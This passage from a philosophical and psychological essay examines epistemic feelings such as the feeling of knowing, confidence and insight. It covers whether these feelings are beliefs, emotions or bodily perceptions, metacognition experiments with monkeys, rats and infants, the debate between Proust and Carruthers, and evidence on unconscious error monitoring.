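Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018), writing before Nguyen, defend the feeling of insight as a "fast and frugal" substitute for a slow review of the evidence, and point out that answers with an aha are more often right. On this view, a signal that can be faked may still be worth using, just as people accept banknotes even though some are forged. The induced insights also give this defence some support, since they shifted belief only a little and had no detectable effect when ten seconds separated the anagram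 from the claim.

I think the defence works for puzzles but is much weaker for politics. The accuracy figures come from problems with one right answer, most of them set by people who weren't trying to mislead anyone. People who accept a false worldview may never find out, unlike a shop that has taken a forged banknote. A worldview can also produce the feeling again with each new event it explains, unlike a single anagram.

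## Whether epistemic feelings are emotions, perceptions or judgments

Whether people can argue themselves out of a false sense of clarity depends partly on what kind of mental state it is. If it is a belief, good evidence against it should remove it. If it is a sensation, like the ache of a bruise, it may persist whatever the person believes. Emotions seem to fall in between, since someone frightened by a snake usually calms down on learning that it is plastic, though not always at once. Philosophers have defended all three views of epistemic feelings, mostly in discussing the feeling of knowing.

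### The feeling of knowing as a belief

The simplest view, called doxastic (from the Greek for "belief"), is that the feeling of knowing the capital of Brazil is just the belief that one knows it. Some philosophers, including Martha Nussbaum and Robert Solomon, hold that emotions in general are judgments, and the doxastic view applies the same idea to epistemic feelings. It appeals mainly because it explains what the feeling is about. A belief can easily be about both one's memory and the capital of Brazil, but it is harder to see how a pleasant sensation could be.

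Arango-Muñoz objects that people can't form the belief that they know something before they have the answer. He starts from an account of how people ordinarily find out what they believe. A woman who wonders whether she believes it is raining looks out of the window. If she sees rain, she puts "I believe that" in front of "it is raining". Philosophers call this an ascent routine, and it needs a proposition to start from. Someone who feels that she knows the capital of Brazil, but hasn't yet thought of Brasilia, has nothing to put after "I know that". The same is true of the tip-of-the-tongue state and the feeling of forgetting. He concludes that the feeling comes first and prompts the belief that one knows or has forgotten something.

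Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian describe a case that fits this order. A friend on his way to a cycling tour in the south of France got into a car at the railway station and felt uncomfortable and slightly sad, without knowing why. As the feeling became clearer, he recognised it as the sense of having forgotten something. He realised that he had left his favourite hat on the train only when he got out at the start of the tour. If he remembered the order of events correctly, he had the feeling before any belief about forgetting.

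People can believe they know an answer before they recall it. Their belief must then rest on something other than the answer, but that needn't be a feeling. The cues that produce the feeling of knowing, such as a familiar question, could lead straight to the belief. A regular at a pub quiz may think "I'll know this one" as soon as he hears the word "football", without first having a feeling of knowing.

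### Confidence in an answer one already has

The argument doesn't apply to feelings whose object the person is aware of, and Arango-Muñoz himself says that confidence, rightness, error and understanding are such feelings. A student who answers "Belgrade" when asked for the capital of Serbia knows what she is confident about, so a defender of the doxastic view can say that her confidence is simply a strong belief that the capital is Belgrade.

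She can use the ascent routine to find out what she believes, but not how sure to be. She may have reasons for her confidence, such as remembering a map, but people often can't state any. Topolinski and Reber's participants were more likely to accept a solution when it appeared a tenth of a second sooner, though none of them would have given the timing as a reason. This doesn't refute the doxastic view either, because the strength of a belief can also have causes the believer is unaware of.

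A better argument that epistemic feelings are not beliefs is that the two can conflict about the same answer. A woman who has checked that the ball costs 5 cents may still feel drawn to 10 cents. If that feeling were a belief, she would believe two incompatible answers at once. The conflict can also go the other way, as with the student who finds a problem easy but gives a low rating because she thinks she is bad at mathematics.

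Arango-Muñoz had a similar experience at Madrid airport, where he found his passport missing. He felt confident that he had seen it the night before, although all the evidence suggested that his memory was wrong. Two weeks later someone found the passport behind a table in his hotel room, and he remembered putting it on the table next to his luggage. One could call his confidence a stubborn belief, but that description fits the case of the woman with the sum less well.

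The argument from conflict applies to feelings with and without a present object, so it is a stronger objection to the doxastic view than the argument from the absent answer. It is also compatible with beliefs causing feelings. Arango-Muñoz accepts, for example, that dwelling on how unreliable one's memory is can cause a strong feeling of uncertainty.

### Whether pleasant and unpleasant feelings are emotions

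Loev (2022), in *Epistemic Feelings are Affective Experiences*, argues that epistemic feelings have both characteristic features of affect, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how stirred up or calm the person is). Introspection seems to count against this, because someone who feels that he knows his own phone number doesn't notice much pleasure or excitement. Loev therefore turns to physiology and behaviour for evidence.

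Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024) describe some of this evidence in *Metacognitive Feelings*. Topolinski and Strack (2009) showed people sets of three words, some of which were all related to a fourth word, as "salt", "deep" and "foam" are to "sea", and some of which were not, such as "dream", "ball" and "book". The related sets increased activity in the muscle used to smile and reduced it in the muscle used to frown. In other experiments, changing how pleasant something was changed people's judgments of whether it was familiar or coherent. People stopped relying on a pleasant reaction when they could attribute it to something irrelevant.

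Loev concludes that people use valence and arousal to do tasks such as judging whether three words belong together, and that these properties therefore constitute epistemic feelings. The experiments support the first claim much better than the second. A person could use slight pleasure as a cue that the words belong together, and the feeling that they do might be a separate state. Valence and arousal also seem too coarse to distinguish epistemic feelings from one another. The feeling of knowing and the feeling of rightness can both be mildly pleasant, but the first prompts a person to search and the second prompts them to stop.

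Even if epistemic feelings are affective, they may not be emotions. Meylan (2014), in *Epistemic Emotions*, lists five features that every emotion must have. An emotion is felt, comes with bodily changes, is pleasant or unpleasant, presents its object as good or bad in some respect, and can be correct or incorrect and justified or unjustified. If Jeanne is afraid of a dog, the dog seems dangerous to her, and her fear is correct if the dog is dangerous. Meylan argues that epistemic feelings don't present their objects as good or bad. When someone feels that she knows a name, she is aware of knowing it, but her knowing doesn't strike her as good or bad.

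Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian agree that epistemic feelings aren't emotions but reject this reason. In their view, a feeling's positive or negative tone is an evaluation of how well a mental process will go, is going or has gone. This is more convincing for some feelings than for others. Meylan's list of examples includes the feeling of familiarity, and a face can seem familiar without seeming good or bad. The list omits the feeling of error, which does seem to present thinking as having gone wrong.

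If Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian are right about evaluation, epistemic feelings seem to have most or all of Meylan's features, which makes it harder to say why they aren't emotions. The two philosophers distinguish them in other ways, saying that emotions can be unconscious, whereas feelings can't, and that emotions often involve beliefs and desires. Meylan denies that emotions can be unconscious, because she thinks a person can fail to notice an emotion but can't have one without feeling anything. Not all emotions involve beliefs and desires. There is thus better evidence that epistemic feelings are affective than that they are or aren't emotions, since the latter question depends largely on how one defines "emotion".

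### The water diviner

The remaining position is that epistemic feelings are like perceptions. They can't be perceptions of the missing answer, because people in a tip-of-the-tongue state are not aware of the word they are looking for. Arango-Muñoz adds that perception normally shows how things are now, while the feeling of knowing concerns something one could do. He compares it to feeling able to jump a certain distance without having jumped it.

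The philosopher Jérôme Dokic suggests that in epistemic feelings people perceive their own body. In *Seeds of self-knowledge*, Dokic (2012) observes that people often judge that something is so just because they feel that it is, and that such judgments seem to supply information they could hardly get in any other way. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian call his explanation the "water diviner" model. A diviner claims to find underground water through bodily sensations. The sensations are not about water, but if they reliably occurred where there was water, the diviner could use them to decide where to dig. According to Dokic, the feeling of knowing is a diffuse bodily experience that reliably occurs when a piece of information is in memory.

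Dokic's model explains how people can learn about their memories without retrieving anything from them. It requires neither a prior belief that one knows nor a monitor that inspects the contents of memory. Dokic has also proposed that feelings of certainty in perception indicate how easily a belief could have been false. The feeling of knowing is not always reliable, however, and on Koriat's misleading questions it bore no relation to whether students could recognise the answer. The model can allow for this if the feeling is reliable in ordinary conditions, as a thermometer can be reliable and still give wrong readings in direct sunlight.

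It is harder to explain how a bodily sensation leads to a thought about something else, such as Brazil. The person has to know what the sensation means. Arango-Muñoz proposes that people learn rules for this, which they may follow without being able to state them. Some rules link a feeling to an action, such as searching memory, and others link it to a belief, such as the belief that one can remember the answer. He also suggests that people interpret their own feelings with the same ability they use to work out what others are thinking. His reason is that when people can't recall the answer, they know their own minds no better than they know other people's.

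The rules still don't explain why the tip-of-the-tongue feeling seems to be about one particular word. Either Brown or McNeill, trying to remember the name Cornish Street, could reject "Congress". Arango-Muñoz takes such rejections as evidence that the feeling is directed at a specific word, even when the person can't say which. A defender of Dokic could reply that the person rejects the word from memory and the feeling only encourages them to keep searching. That is plausible, since people can also recognise a wrong name when they don't feel close to remembering the right one.

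### How strong the bodily evidence is

Several experimenters have tested whether changing people's bodily states changes their feelings. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian report that Koriat and Nussinson (2009) asked people to frown during a mental task, and that frowning gave them a sense of mental effort. The feeling of knowing was associated with a relaxed frowning muscle, and the feeling of difficulty with a tense one. Because the experimenters told people to frown, the frown must have helped cause the sense of effort. But people know that they frown when they find something hard, so they may have judged the task to be hard because they were frowning.

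Goldinger and Hansen avoided this problem in 2005 by using a signal too faint to notice. In half the trials of a recognition test, the participant's seat vibrated slightly just as the item appeared. The vibration made people more likely to say that they had seen the item before, whether or not they had, and it didn't make recognition more accurate. They can't have reasoned from a vibration they hadn't noticed, so it must have made items seem more familiar, or at least made people readier to call them familiar.

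Fiacconi and colleagues (2016) showed people faces at different points in their heartbeat, either at systole, when signals from the heart to the brain are strongest, or at diastole, when they are weakest. People were more likely to judge a face familiar at systole, but only when they couldn't recollect having seen it. This is probably the best evidence for Dokic's view, since the heart is a natural source of such signals, unlike a vibrating seat. Allen and colleagues found that cues of disgust that people didn't consciously see raised their arousal and altered their confidence in judgments about movement.

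These results make it likely that the body contributes to familiarity and confidence, but the evidence about the feeling of knowing is weaker. In a 2017 study by Fiacconi and colleagues, among people who were good at sensing their own bodies, larger increases in heart rate for items they had seen before went with larger differences in the feeling of knowing. However, the heart may have sped up because people recognised the items, and played no part in producing the feeling.

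On Dokic's account, an epistemic feeling is a bodily experience, so it isn't enough to show that bodily signals contribute to the feeling. To test the account, experimenters would have to block those signals and see whether the feeling disappeared, and none of these studies did so. Evidence from the brain isn't decisive either. Arango-Muñoz points out that studies of epistemic feelings mostly implicate the prefrontal cortex, whereas primary emotions such as fear depend on regions below the cortex. He thinks it remains unclear how far bodily accounts of emotion apply to epistemic feelings.

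### A prediction about one's own thinking

Fernández Velasco and Loev combine the affective and bodily accounts in one mechanism. They use predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its input and tries to reduce prediction error, the mismatch between prediction and input, over time. It does this either by changing its predictions or by acting to make them come true. It gives more weight to errors from sources it expects to be reliable. A driver, for example, relies less on what she sees and more on her memory of the road on a foggy night than on a clear day.

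On their account, valence depends on how fast the brain expects error to fall. An experience is pleasant if the brain expects error to fall and unpleasant if it expects error to rise. In an epistemic feeling, the expectation concerns a mental process such as a search of memory. The brain bases this expectation on features of the question, on how error has been changing so far, and on changes in the heart and other organs. The feeling evaluates the process and makes some next steps more likely than others.

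They illustrate this with the sentence "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped". Most readers can't make sense of it, and the unexpected failure makes them feel confused. When they get the hint "parachute", the error drops suddenly and they feel a pleasant aha. The account also explains why the feeling of knowing ends. Someone asked for the capital of Nepal may expect to retrieve it and feel that she knows it. If the search drags on, she expects less and the feeling fades, perhaps into an unpleasant tip-of-the-tongue state. If she thinks of Kathmandu, the feeling also fades, because no error is left to reduce.

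Because valence depends on the expected rate of progress, a task that is nearly finished can feel worse than one that has barely begun. Suppose a man has solved 12 of the 15 clues in one crossword and expects to solve one more in the next ten minutes. In another crossword, he has solved 3 of 15 and expects to solve five more in the same time. The second crossword should feel better.

Fernández Velasco and Loev say that a study would seriously challenge their account if it modelled these expected rates and found that they didn't predict how pleasant or intense the feelings were. They also predict that unnoticed changes in the body, such as a faster heartbeat, should influence epistemic feelings of every kind. All the feelings should be accompanied by activity in a network that includes the amygdala, the insula and the anterior cingulate. Drugs such as haloperidol, which blocks a dopamine receptor,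 should separate the feelings from people's performance and from the steps the feelings usually prompt.

The prediction about the heart is the most useful because it could fail for some feelings and not others. If speeding up people's hearts made faces seem familiar but left the feeling of rightness unchanged, the account could not cover epistemic feelings in general. But Fernández Velasco and Loev don't specify whether a faster heart should make people more or less confident, so a change in either direction would seem to support their account. The drug prediction is less distinctive. Lorazepam already separates tip-of-the-tongue states from recall, and a theory based on familiarity and accessibility could explain a similar result with haloperidol.

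In 2008 Hansen and colleagues found that people were more likely to judge a statement true if it was easy to read, but only if the statements before it were harder to read. This seems to be a counterexample to Fernández Velasco and Loev's account, because an unexpectedly readable statement is a prediction error and so might be expected to feel bad. They reply that the feeling depends on how fast people expect error to fall, and that a sudden improvement leads people to expect further success. The reply is consistent with their account, but they gave it after the result was known. They also acknowledge the worry that predictive processing is so flexible that it could model anything. Simpler theories can also explain most of the experiments they cite, including the one in which solving an anagram made a claim seem truer. The account is a promising way of unifying the evidence, but so far little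 evidence favors it over simpler theories.

### Feelings that need concepts

Epistemic feelings may also be too varied for a single description. Arango-Muñoz thinks that some require concepts and others don't. A baby or a monkey can feel uncertain without having the concept of uncertainty, although Proust and Carruthers disagree about whether such creatures monitor their own minds. But the feeling of forgetting requires the concept of forgetting, and in the strict sense only someone with the concept of knowledge can have a feeling of knowing. Arango-Muñoz quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's observation that a baby can be thirsty, but thirst for a cup of hot, sweet tea takes more sophistication.

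According to Arango-Muñoz, the simpler epistemic feelings are pleasant or unpleasant experiences that prompt an action, as when uncertainty makes an animal look for more information. In the more complex ones, a mental concept becomes part of the experience. The feeling of error, for example, makes a person go back over a thought and ask whether it is true. If Arango-Muñoz is right, the more complex feelings are closer to judgments than the simpler ones are, though they still differ from beliefs.

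His evidence is the effect of asking people about forgetting instead of remembering, which Finn replicated in 2008. Joëlle Proust, in *The Representational Structure of Feelings*, denies that concepts are part of any feeling. She argues that background beliefs can override a feeling's control over what a person does but can't fully suppress the feeling. *The Extension of the Indicator-Function of Feelings*, a commentary on her paper, takes the intermediate position that feelings don't contain concepts but concepts can influence them.

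Neither ratings nor the cyclist's story can show which of these views is right. His sadness might have turned into a feeling of forgetting when he applied the concept, or he might have had the same feeling throughout and only later recognised what it was. An experimenter could record activity in the frowning muscle while asking some people about remembering and others about forgetting. If the wording changed the ratings but not the muscle activity, it would probably affect only how people interpret the feeling.

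### What depends on the classification

The three positions imply different accounts of what goes wrong when a feeling misleads someone. Suppose a quiz contestant feels that she knows the name of Mercury's moon, though Mercury has no moon. If the feeling is a belief, it is false, and she should give it up when someone tells her so. If it is a bodily sensation, it is neither true nor false, and her mistake was to take it as a sign that she knew the answer. If it is an emotion, the feeling itself is incorrect, just as fear of a harmless dog is.

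Philosophers also distinguish whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is useful. Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock, in *A Fitting Definition of Epistemic Emotions*, give the example of a demon who threatens to kill you unless you are afraid of a harmless potato. Fearing the potato would be useful but not fitting, because the potato isn't dangerous. Similarly, a student's confidence may help her get through an exam even if her answers don't merit it. Bodily sensations such as aches can be useful or reliable, but it makes little sense to ask whether they are fitting.

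The distinction also affects which emotions count as epistemic. Meylan doubts that there is such a kind, because she thinks an epistemic emotion would have to present its object as true in some specific way, and even surprise doesn't do that. Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock reply that her test is too strict, since being justified is clearly epistemic but isn't a way of being true. They count an emotion as epistemic if it is fitting because of some epistemic evaluation. Surprise qualifies because it is fitting when one's expectations were wrong. If the feeling of error is an emotion, it should qualify too. The feeling of knowing is a less clear case, because someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia can still be right that an answer will come to mind.

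The classification affects how to help people with misleading feelings. If a student's feeling of knowing is a judgment, evidence against her answer should weaken it, so a teacher could show her that the answer is wrong. If the feeling is a sensation that she interprets, it may help more to explain where it came from, for instance by telling her that the question seems familiar only because she read the same words an hour ago. The experiments in which people discounted a pleasant reaction once they had another explanation for it suggest that this can work, at least when the explanation comes before they have made up their minds.

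## Whether monitoring must represent the mind, or be felt

Monkeys probably have no concept of memory or familiarity, yet they turn down memory tests that they would be likely to fail. If they do so by monitoring their own memories, monitoring can't require thoughts about one's own mind. It may not require a feeling either, since people sometimes correct mistakes without noticing that they made any.

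### Animals that decline hard trials

The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues let animals decline to answer a question. In the usual form of the test, which Carruthers and Williams (2019) describe in *Comparative Metacognition*, a macaque compares two things, such as the lengths of two lines. A right answer earns a reward, a wrong answer brings a dull wait, and a third response moves the animal straight on to the next trial. Most macaques use the third response more often as the comparison gets harder. According to Discover's *Monkeys Show They Know What They Know*, Smith's team also trained two rhesus monkeys to report whether they had seen an image in a series or answer "don't know".

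The line test has a simpler explanation. A monkey may have learned that nearly equal lines usually lead to a wait, and avoid them as it would a bitter fruit. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, addressed this problem by testing memory. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several. On some trials it could decline the test before the pictures appeared and take a less attractive food, so there was no difficult picture in front of it to avoid. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys declined more tests after long delays, when they had forgotten more, and their scores stayed high after these delays if they could decline. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that, in similar tasks, monkeys tended to decline when the experimenters had shown them nothing to remember.

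Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60 trials out of 100 and guesses among four pictures on the rest. If it has to take every test, it gets 60 + 10 = 70 per cent right. If it declines 40 tests at random, it still gets about 70 per cent of the others right. Its accuracy improves only if it tends to decline when it has forgotten. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys that had to remember the order in which images had appeared were also more accurate on tests they chose than on compulsory ones.

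Monkeys can also judge answers they have already given. Kornell, Son and Terrace let them bet on each answer by touching one of two symbols. One symbol gave a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and the other always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky symbol more often after right answers.

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, describes evidence from recordings of single neurons in rats by Adam Kepecs and colleagues, who published their first results in 2008. A rat smelled a mixture of two odours and indicated which was stronger. The reward came after several seconds, during which the rat could give up and start a new trial. Rats tended to give up when their choice was uncertain. The same mixture led to a right choice on some trials and a wrong one on others, so a rat couldn't judge from the mixture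 alone whether to wait. The activity of about 20 per cent of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, predicted whether the choice was right, and Proust reports that this activity followed accuracy and not expected reward.

A rat could wait longer after right choices than after wrong ones without any thought about its own mind. Suppose a mixture contains 54 per cent of odour A, but noise in the rat's nose and brain makes it seem, equally often, to contain 45, 51, 57 or 63 per cent. The rat chooses A whenever the apparent share is above 50, so it is wrong on one trial in four. On that trial the apparent share is 5 points from 50, while on the others it is 1, 7 or 13 points away, an average of 7. For an easier mixture with 58 per cent of A, the apparent shares are 49, 55, 61 and 67, so the distance is 1 point after the wrong choice and averages 11 after the right ones.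 A rat that waits longer the further the apparent share is from 50 will therefore wait longer, on average, after right choices, though it is responding only to how the mixture smelled.

### A sense of ability without a concept of mind

The philosopher Joëlle Proust regards such behaviour as procedural metacognition, a sense of what one can do, which requires no concept of mind. A person needs a concept of herself and a concept of solving to believe "I solved this problem", but on Proust's account she needs neither to feel uncertain. The feeling depends mostly on how the processing goes, for instance how long an answer takes to arrive. An animal can learn from its own successes and failures how far to rely on such feelings.

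On this account an animal has to learn how good it is at a type of task, how likely it is to succeed on a given trial, and how sure it should be before it takes a risk. Zakrzewski and colleagues tested the last of these in 2014. Monkeys earned tokens for classifying patterns correctly, but one mistake lost them all their saved tokens. After seeing a pattern, a monkey could cash in its tokens before classifying it, but this meant an unpleasant wait.

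A monkey with *N* tokens and a probability *p* of being right loses *N*(1 − *p*) tokens on average if it doesn't cash in. Suppose the wait that comes with cashing in is as bad as losing one token. A monkey with five tokens and a 70 per cent chance of being right should cash in, because it would otherwise lose 1.5 tokens on average. It shouldn't cash in with five tokens and a 90 per cent chance, or with two tokens and a 70 per cent chance, because the average losses would be only 0.5 and 0.6 tokens. The monkeys cashed in mostly when they were uncertain. They can't have been avoiding hard patterns, because they still had to classify the pattern afterwards.

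Proust finds the same ability in children too young to describe it. Paulus and colleagues taught three-and-a-half-year-olds pairs of animals and objects, tested them, and asked them to rate their confidence on a row of smiling and frowning faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly.

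Goupil and Kouider (2016) studied infants of 12 and 18 months. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, and after a delay the infant pointed to one. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the experimenters could measure how long the infant kept searching. Search time depended on both the delay and whether the infant had pointed to the right box. Proust argues that if search time depended only on the strength of the memory, only the delay should matter. This doesn't follow, because memories can differ in strength after the same delay. An infant who remembered well would both point correctly and search for longer.

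### Carruthers's alternative

Peter Carruthers and David Williams accept that monkeys make flexible decisions and aren't just conditioned to avoid certain stimuli, but they deny that these decisions are about the monkeys' own minds. They call a process metacognitive only if it is about another mental process. Controlling one isn't enough. Attention, for example, controls perception without being about it. They allow that a creature could represent its mental states without concepts, as a person can see a colour without having a word for it, but it would still have to represent them to be metacognitive.

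On their account, a macaque looking at two nearly equal lines imagines each answer, expects a wait either way, and finds skipping more attractive, so it is estimating a risk in the world. Studies of capuchin monkeys provide some support for this account. Capuchins didn't use the skip response sensibly in the original test, and some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested instead that capuchins care less about risk. Guessing between two options succeeds half the time. When experimenters raised the number of options to six, cutting that rate to about 17 per cent, the capuchins began to skip adaptively.

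The same reasoning applies to Hampton's monkeys. If a monkey still has an image of the picture in mind, the test looks promising, and if it doesn't, the other food looks better. Carruthers and Williams conclude that the monkey needs a memory but needn't monitor it. Hampton (2019) still thinks that some of what monkeys do in these tests depends on introspecting private mental states.

Carruthers attributes the search for information to curiosity. A monkey that hasn't seen which of two places holds food will look before it chooses. People in that position would say they wanted to know, which sounds like a desire about their own knowledge. Carruthers argues that the monkey is in a state whose content is a question about the world, such as where the food is. The state prompts the monkey to look and ends when it has an answer. Pigeons will accept less food to learn a few seconds early whether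 any is coming. In 2023, Louise Goupil and Proust proposed, against Carruthers, that curiosity is itself a metacognitive feeling.

If monkeys could already monitor their minds, Carruthers and Williams argue, evolution should have made humans much better at it than they are, because humans depend so heavily on learning. But people's feelings of knowing are fairly accurate on ordinary questions and fail mostly on misleading ones, which may be the best that low-effort cues allow.

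### A separate mechanism

One can hold that epistemic feelings monitor the mind without holding that a special mechanism produces them. Greely (2021), in *Epistemic feelings, metacognition, and the Lima problem*, criticises a view he calls evaluativism, which he attributes to Proust, Arango-Muñoz and others. On this view, the feelings belong to a distinct and primitive metacognitive mechanism that works on its own inputs, which are cues that tend to accompany memories a person can't reach.

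Greely finds the evidence for this weak. In one group of studies, for example, researchers measured feelings of familiarity by how often people wrongly said they had seen an item before. He points out that this rate measures memory, not what people think of their memory. He also discusses models in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, with different thresholds for different levels of confidence. Good evidence reaches a higher threshold in the same time, so one process can yield both the answer and the confidence, much as the apparent smell of the mixture could give the rat both.

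Greely has the most trouble explaining the results of Reder and of Schwartz and Metcalfe, in which a familiar question strengthened the feeling of knowing without making the answer easier to recall. A single memory system that responds to both the question and the answer might still explain them. Greely doesn't fully agree with Carruthers, because he thinks the feelings may be a form of metacognition that doesn't use concepts. In a later dissertation, *Nonconceptual Metacognition*, he argues that distinguishing what one perceives from what one imagines or remembers is another such ability, and that creatures without concepts of mental states can have it.

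### Which results would settle it

Nicholson and colleagues (2019), including Carruthers and Williams, gave autistic and non-autistic adults a version of the monkeys' task and a task in which they rated their confidence. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups. The autistic adults did as well as the others on the monkeys' task but worse on the rating task, and only performance on the rating task was related to how well people could work out what others were thinking. Carruthers and Williams infer that the monkeys' task isn't metacognitive.

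Proust can accept all of these results, since she holds that procedural metacognition is separate from beliefs about one's mind and doesn't depend on understanding other people. The missing correlation is also weak evidence by itself, because Rahnev found that most measures of metacognition have poor test-retest reliability. If each task had a reliability of 0.3 and the underlying abilities correlated at 0.5, the expected observed correlation would be only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Carruthers and Williams suggest testing whether a second metacognitive task interferes with the search for information. If it didn't, Proust could again say that the two tasks use different kinds of metacognition.

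An experiment like Reder's, which made a monkey's prompts more familiar without improving its memory for the answers, would be more informative. If the monkey then accepted more tests but scored no better, it would be relying on a sign that usually accompanies a memory rather than on the memory itself. Carruthers and Williams explain Hampton's results by whether the monkey has a memory, and that explanation doesn't predict this. They could still reply that familiar prompts are easier to process, and that this ease is pleasant and made the test seem more attractive.

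Researchers could also separate being right from being rewarded. In nearly all these experiments a right answer earns food, so an animal's estimate of its chance of being right rises and falls with its estimate of its chance of getting food. If wrong answers earned as much food as right ones, an animal that tracks only food would have no reason to treat uncertain trials differently. If an animal still took a second look on those trials, it would seem to care about being right, although Carruthers might attribute this to curiosity.

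Experiments make it very likely that animals use signals that track their own accuracy, without needing a concept of mind. Whether these signals are about the mind or only about smells, lines and food is partly a matter of definition. Carruthers objects that on Proust's definition the systems that guide movement or combine sight with touch would also count as metacognitive, making the term trivial. Proust replies that those systems drive behaviour automatically, whereas monitoring produces conscious feelings that a person can act on or ignore. Her defence therefore depends on whether monitoring has to be conscious.

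### Monitoring without awareness

Lynne Reder and Christian Schunn argued in 1996 that people can monitor their thinking and choose a strategy without being aware of doing so. Their main support is Reder's arithmetic experiments, in which familiar numbers swayed people's quick choices. But the participants may have felt that a problem was answerable without knowing why. As Carruthers and Williams point out, psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often can't identify what caused them to act, even when the cause is a thought or feeling they are aware of.

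Research on errors bears more directly on the question. About a tenth of a second after a person presses the wrong key, electrodes on the scalp pick up a dip in voltage called the error-related negativity. For about a decade, researchers found that the dip was about the same size whether or not the person noticed the mistake. In *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness* (Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois, 2011), 14 adults responded quickly to some stimuli, held back on others, and pressed a second key if they noticed a mistake. A later rise in voltage, the error positivity, followed the mistakes they reported but not the ones they missed. These results suggested that the brain registers an error first and the person becomes aware of it afterwards, if at all.

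Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, doubt this, because people who half suspect a mistake may not report it, and researchers then count it as unnoticed. In an experiment they had published a year earlier, people judged each of their responses right or wrong and then bet a high, medium or low sum on the judgment. Averaged over all bets, the dip was again the same size for noticed and unnoticed errors. But when people had bet heavily that a wrong response was right, the dip was no larger than after a correct response. Orr and Hester (2012), in *Error-related anterior cingulate cortex activity and the prediction of conscious error awareness*, describe similarly conflicting results for the brain region that probably generates the dip. Most studies had found that its activity didn't predict whether people noticed an error,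 but two recent ones had found more activity when people noticed.

In *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013) flashed a digit followed by other symbols that often kept people from consciously seeing it. People quickly pressed a key to classify the digit, then reported whether they had seen it and whether they thought they had made a mistake. The error-related negativity appeared only when they had seen the digit, but even when they hadn't, they could tell their errors from their correct responses better than chance. The team proposed two mechanisms, a conscious one that evaluates each response and an unconscious one that estimates the odds of being right. In a lecture at the Collège de France, one of the team's members, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2026), still listed error detection among the processes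 that can run unconsciously.

A few misclassified trials could produce such a result. Suppose people make 100 errors on trials where they say they saw nothing, but actually glimpsed the digit on 10 of them. If they recognise all 10 and guess about the other 90, they will judge about 55 of the 100 correctly (10 + 45), which is better than chance even though they were only guessing when they hadn't seen the digit. Experimenters can reduce this problem by letting people report faint glimpses, but they can't rule it out as long as they rely on reports.

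Even if the digits were truly invisible, the experiment would show that people can judge their errors without seeing the stimulus, but not that they do so without a feeling. A person can press a key in response to something he didn't see and still have a distinct sense that it was the wrong key.

Blindsight, which results from damage to the part of the cortex that first processes signals from the eyes, raises the same issue. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they often guess correctly when asked what is there. In 2007 Persaud and colleagues had a man with blindsight, known as GY, bet on his guesses. He was right about 70 per cent of the time but placed the larger bet on only about half of his right answers. At even odds, a £1 bet on guesses like his wins 70p − 30p = 40p on average, so he should always have placed the larger bet. The experiment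 suggests that he could use visual information to guess but could use it much less to judge his guesses. However, people who dislike losing may bet low even when they feel fairly confident, so bets are an imperfect measure of confidence.

The clearest cases of unfelt monitoring involve small, fast corrections. Ficarella, Rochet and Burle, in *Becoming aware of subliminal responses*, recorded activity in the muscles people use to respond. Sometimes the muscles for the wrong response began to contract. People corrected all of these partial errors but were poor at noticing them. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* reports evidence from nearly 15,000 typing errors by 145 people that typists also repair some mistakes without being aware of it. Proust could exclude both kinds of correction as automatic, just as she excludes the control of movement. But if she counts only conscious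 monitoring as metacognition, then metacognition is conscious by definition.

### What feeling might add

If some monitoring works without feeling, then feeling must have some other use or none at all. One proposal is that it motivates people. Unpleasant uncertainty makes a person look again, and a tip-of-the-tongue state makes people want the answer far more. Motivation is central to several recent accounts, including Goupil and Proust's account of curiosity and Fernández Velasco and Loev's theory of predicted progress. They give good reasons to think that the signal must be positive or negative and must make some actions more likely. Typists make corrections they don't notice, which shows that a signal can change behaviour without being felt, but these corrections fix a slip already under way. A feeling may be more useful for keeping someone at a task for minutes, as when a person keeps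 returning to a forgotten name.

Proust also proposes that feelings give an agent a common currency for comparing unlike things. The monkeys with tokens had to weigh their chance of being right against the number of tokens at stake and the unpleasantness of a wait. A single feeling of how good each option is would let them compare all three. But the formula for their choice needs only a number for each option, and neurons can encode numbers. The proposal explains why the brain needs a summary signal, but gives little reason to think the signal must be felt. Proust calls the need for conscious feeling arguable.

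Koriat's proposal, which Proust calls the cross-over principle, gives feelings a more specific task. The result of an automatic inference reaches consciousness as a feeling, so the person has the flexibility to use it or set it aside. In 2008 Nussinson and Koriat showed people the solutions to some anagrams, then had them judge how hard the anagrams would be for others. People judged the ones whose solutions they had seen to be easier. When they learned that knowing the solutions had biased them, they corrected their ratings, but under time pressure they made the same mistake again. The feeling evidently persisted, and people could overrule it when they had time. A bias that never entered awareness would be much harder to correct.

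This is the strongest of the proposals because it explains what a feeling allows that an automatic adjustment doesn't, and so why the signal should be available for deliberate thought. Many philosophers distinguish such availability from felt quality, what it is like to have the feeling, and Koriat's argument would apply equally to a signal that was available but not felt. The question of whether an available signal is also felt arises for language models that can use estimates of their own confidence, too.

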